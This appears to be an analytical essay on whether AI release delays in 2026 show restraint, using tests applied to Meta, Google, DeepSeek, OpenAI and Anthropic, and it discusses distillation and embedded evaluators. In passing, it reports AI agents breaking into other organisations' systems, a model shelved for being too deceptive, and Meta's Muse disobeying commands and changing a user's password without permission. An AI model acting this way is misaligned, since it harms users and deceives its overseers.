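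A delay that hurt the company is better evidence of restraint than one that didn't, but only if the company could have ended it, because forced delays hurt companies too. Delays that involve a larger sacrifice can also persuade others more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. A pause would show this only if the United States gave something up by pausing.

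The last test is whether an outsider can verify any of the answers to the earlier tests. This determines how much those answers can be trusted, though it doesn't show what caused the delay.

| Delay | Did it work inside the company? | Did other work continue? | Did rivals slow? | Cost to the company | Outside check | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Yes, but its security failed | Yes | Anthropic paused some training too | Three or four weeks of progress | Of the Hugging Face attack, not of the pauses | Mostly forced by security faults |
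| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | No | Up to 27 days of sales | Once customers had it | Mostly chosen |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, but it was too deceptive | Yes | No | A few weeks of sales | None | Part choice, part technical |
| Claude Mythos | Yes | Yes | No | Probably a significant part of a lead of several months | Partners used it from April | Chosen |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | Not trained yet | Yes | No | A start at least six weeks late | The prospectus | Probably chosen |

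Mythos is the table's best-supported example of a chosen delay, because people outside Anthropic were using the model while the public waited. But nobody outside the company could check the two months before April. The training pauses show why the third test needs care. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026 because each had found that its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Without that explanation, the two pauses could suggest an agreement or a shared shortage.

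### Four harder cases

| Delay | Did it work inside the company? | Did other work continue? | Did rivals slow? | Cost to the company | Outside check | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse, about April to September 2026 | Yes, with faults | Yes | No | Small | Interviews with insiders | Chosen, until a rival appeared |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June 2026 | Not well enough | Yes | No | A fall in the share price | Anonymous sources | Technical |
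| DeepSeek's V4 models | Unclear before release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Only after release | Uncertain, though chips probably mattered |
| Claude Fable 5, from 12 June 2026 | Yes, it was on sale | Yes | OpenAI limited a launch | 18 days of sales | A US official confirmed the order | Forced by government |

#### Meta's Muse

On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that his company had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Muse is an agent that operates apps on a user's behalf, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it a model. Meta had already released the agent's underlying model, Muse Spark, in April. The delay therefore affected one product and is weak evidence of how fast Meta was developing models.

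*Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, in The Indian Express, reports that Meta had a version of the agent it could have released by then, according to its vice president of AI products. But in tests with Meta's employees, Muse sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites. Customers would dislike both, so even a company with no interest in public safety might have waited.

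In August, an agent from Instinct, a 14-person startup, became popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg, afraid of losing his competitive edge, declared Muse ready despite the risks. In one recent test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched it on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that Instinct was the reason and pointed to the months of delay.

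Meta's safety work could have finished in August by coincidence, but the password incident makes this less likely. If the insiders are right, Meta chose to wait for as long as it had little to lose by waiting. The delay did Meta little harm. Muse still came out three weeks before OpenAI announced a similar agent, and more than 6.6 million people had downloaded it by the time of the article. Zuckerberg's post is right that Meta delayed Muse for safety, but it leaves out how the delay ended.

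#### Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. In mid-July Bloomberg reported that the model was behind schedule because it was not good enough at coding, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026). Google had added more programming examples to the training data in late June, but the model improved less than expected, and the company was reportedly restarting training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners and "shipping quickly across a wide range of models".

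The day before Bloomberg's report, social media posts had claimed the opposite. 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* describes leaks claiming that Gemini 3.5 Pro would be out within 48 hours and had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in internal tests. Both accounts relied on anonymous sources, but later events support Bloomberg's. The model did not come out that week, and Google eventually shelved it.

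A working version of Gemini 3.5 Pro existed. 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reports that it appeared in July on Arena, a site where people compare models, and was gone after 30 minutes. One user managed to try it once. A yes to the first test can therefore mislead, because Google had a model that answered questions but apparently not one that could compete. By August Google ranked eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index, and a release that left it there would have been embarrassing.

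华尔街见闻 also blames bureaucracy, staff losses and a shortage of computing power. Google kept releasing Flash models, which is evidence against a general shortage but not against one that affected only the largest model. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, so the company may also have moved people and machines to the newer models. Whatever the mix of causes, the problem was specific to Google rather than an industry-wide limit on coding ability, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that same month.

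Google does not appear to have presented the delay as caution. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. A company seeking credit for restraint would be unlikely to publicize those signs.

#### DeepSeek's V4 models

It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek, a Chinese company, delayed its V4 models, or for how long. Google's chief executive had named a month for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but the dates people expected for V4 came mostly from the press. That V4 missed those dates doesn't show that DeepSeek's own schedule slipped.

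An earlier DeepSeek model shows how chips could have caused a delay. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia's chips for training. Government pressure, scarce American chips and a technical failure all contributed to the delay, so an outsider who knew about only one of them would have misclassified it.

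Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also says that computing power limits Chinese companies, though Anthropic competes with them. But outsiders can't easily tell how many chips a particular company has. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

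DeepSeek's customers might notice a chip shortage before anyone else. If the company were short of chips in general, it would probably also have to raise prices or limit use of its existing models, whereas a failed training run wouldn't affect those services. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders can test them thoroughly after release, but they can't tell from those tests when the models first worked.

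#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not demanded a general shutdown. But Anthropic had little choice, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

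Outsiders usually have to rely on the company's word, but in this case a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

It is harder to check whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

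A chart of the best models would not show the suspension, because Fable 5 stayed at the top of the ECI. For 18 days, though, the best publicly available model was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored slightly lower. The order may also have slowed development a little, since Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the company's best models in their work.

### Why causes mix

Governments can also make requests instead of giving orders. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI could legally have refused, but Anthropic's experience that month showed what might follow. That experience may also have influenced OpenAI's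 decision in August to tell the White House about Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing it.

Causes can also overlap in time. Suppose a finished model needs 60 days of safety work and the machines to serve it will arrive in 75 days. The company can do the safety work while it waits, so the model comes out after 75 days.

| What the company removes | Delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 days |
| The safety work | 75 days |
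| The chip shortage | 60 days |

The company can truthfully say that it spent 60 days making the model safer, even though this did not delay the release. Something similar could be true of Mythos, if Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve it widely, and of the postponed pretraining, if the machines were busy with other models until January. The useful question is therefore when the model would have come out if the company had skipped the safety work, which can't be determined just from what the company did during the delay.

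Choice and technical trouble overlapped at Meta and Google, as they had with GPT-6.1 Astra, since either company could have released its product by lowering its own standard. How far such a delay shows restraint depends on whether the company set the standard before it knew the result, and whether paying customers would have demanded the same standard anyway. Customers would certainly have noticed poor coding in Gemini but might not have noticed a model's skill at cyberattacks, so holding a model back because of that skill is better evidence of restraint.

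### Followers that slow because leaders do

The five tests assume that the cause of a delay affects the company directly, but a company that learns from its rivals can also slow down because they have stopped showing it anything new. In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American laboratories' work.

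Followers can train their models on a better model's answers (*distillation*), buy training data for much less a few months after the leaders did, and copy methods that the leaders have shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that they also learn from researchers who gossip and change jobs. It mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release.

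The estimate of 13 to 14 months starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should be worth a lead of about 13 months. It estimated from scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation closes about half of that lead. The actual gap, measured by public release dates, is about seven months. ChinaTalk would add two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

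A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling adds a little over three months to the expected lead. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, the advantage would fall to eightfold and the expected lead would fall from 13 months to about 10, a loss of only about a quarter.

Delaying releases could have an even smaller effect on the American lead. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap between them might hardly change. The delay would not slow the leaders' development, but it would slow their followers, who would neither have chosen to slow down nor face a new shortage.

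This could look like a technical limit from outside. Suppose Chinese laboratories lost all contact with American progress and fell from 7 to 14 months behind over one year. In those 12 months, they would make only as much progress as they used to make in five. Every Chinese company would probably slow at about the same time, so an observer applying the third test might conclude that Chinese methods had stopped working. The slowdown would also end by itself, because once the laboratories had lost the benefit of following American work, they would move at the speed of their own research.

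*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes the premise. It accepts that frontier models' answers give a new model a very efficient start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. ChinaTalk replies that distillation is only one of the ways followers benefit. This reply lets ChinaTalk keep its estimate of how much followers depend on the leaders, but it weakens the argument about delayed releases, because gossip and job moves can spread a method before the model that uses it comes out.

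OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, which may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models keep pace through 2027 anyway, distillation probably mattered less than ChinaTalk argues. The test is imperfect because customers can still see coding agents' actions, which are useful training data. Companies' own claims are a poor guide to the gap between Chinese and American models. Moonshot called Kimi K3 comparable to the best American models, while the US and British governments judged it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

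### What embedded evaluators could settle

Embedded evaluators with the access that Anthropic promised in September could apply the first two tests directly, by trying the unreleased model and checking what the company's machines were doing. They could also find out whether safety work had delayed a model or only filled the time while the company waited for machines. The test results from June would show whether Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had failed at coding, and whether Meta had fixed the password fault before it launched Muse.

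Most of these findings are dates or yes-or-no answers, which would reveal little about how a company trains its models. So Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of METR's report applies much less to these findings.

Evaluators would find other questions harder to answer. Comparing rivals requires access to several companies, and records can't always show why an executive made a decision. If Zuckerberg thought about both safety and Instinct in August, meeting minutes may not show which mattered more.

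Evaluators may also lose their independence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but that the law requires banks to accept supervisors. He expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspect, and well-paid ones to depend on the same funders as those companies. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that evaluators can remain independent. But Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, and a company is most likely to do that when it has something to hide. A legal right of access would prevent this, and public funding would reduce evaluators' financial conflicts of interest.

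Some evidence doesn't require anyone inside the company. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) followed OpenAI's example and published the pretraining *loss* of Anthropic's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is the same kind of measure as OpenAI's log-perplexity, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If a company published each model's loss as soon as pretraining ended, outsiders would know that the model existed and whether this stage had gone well. They would still need an evaluator to confirm the figure, and they wouldn't learn about faults that appear in later training, such as the deceptive behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.
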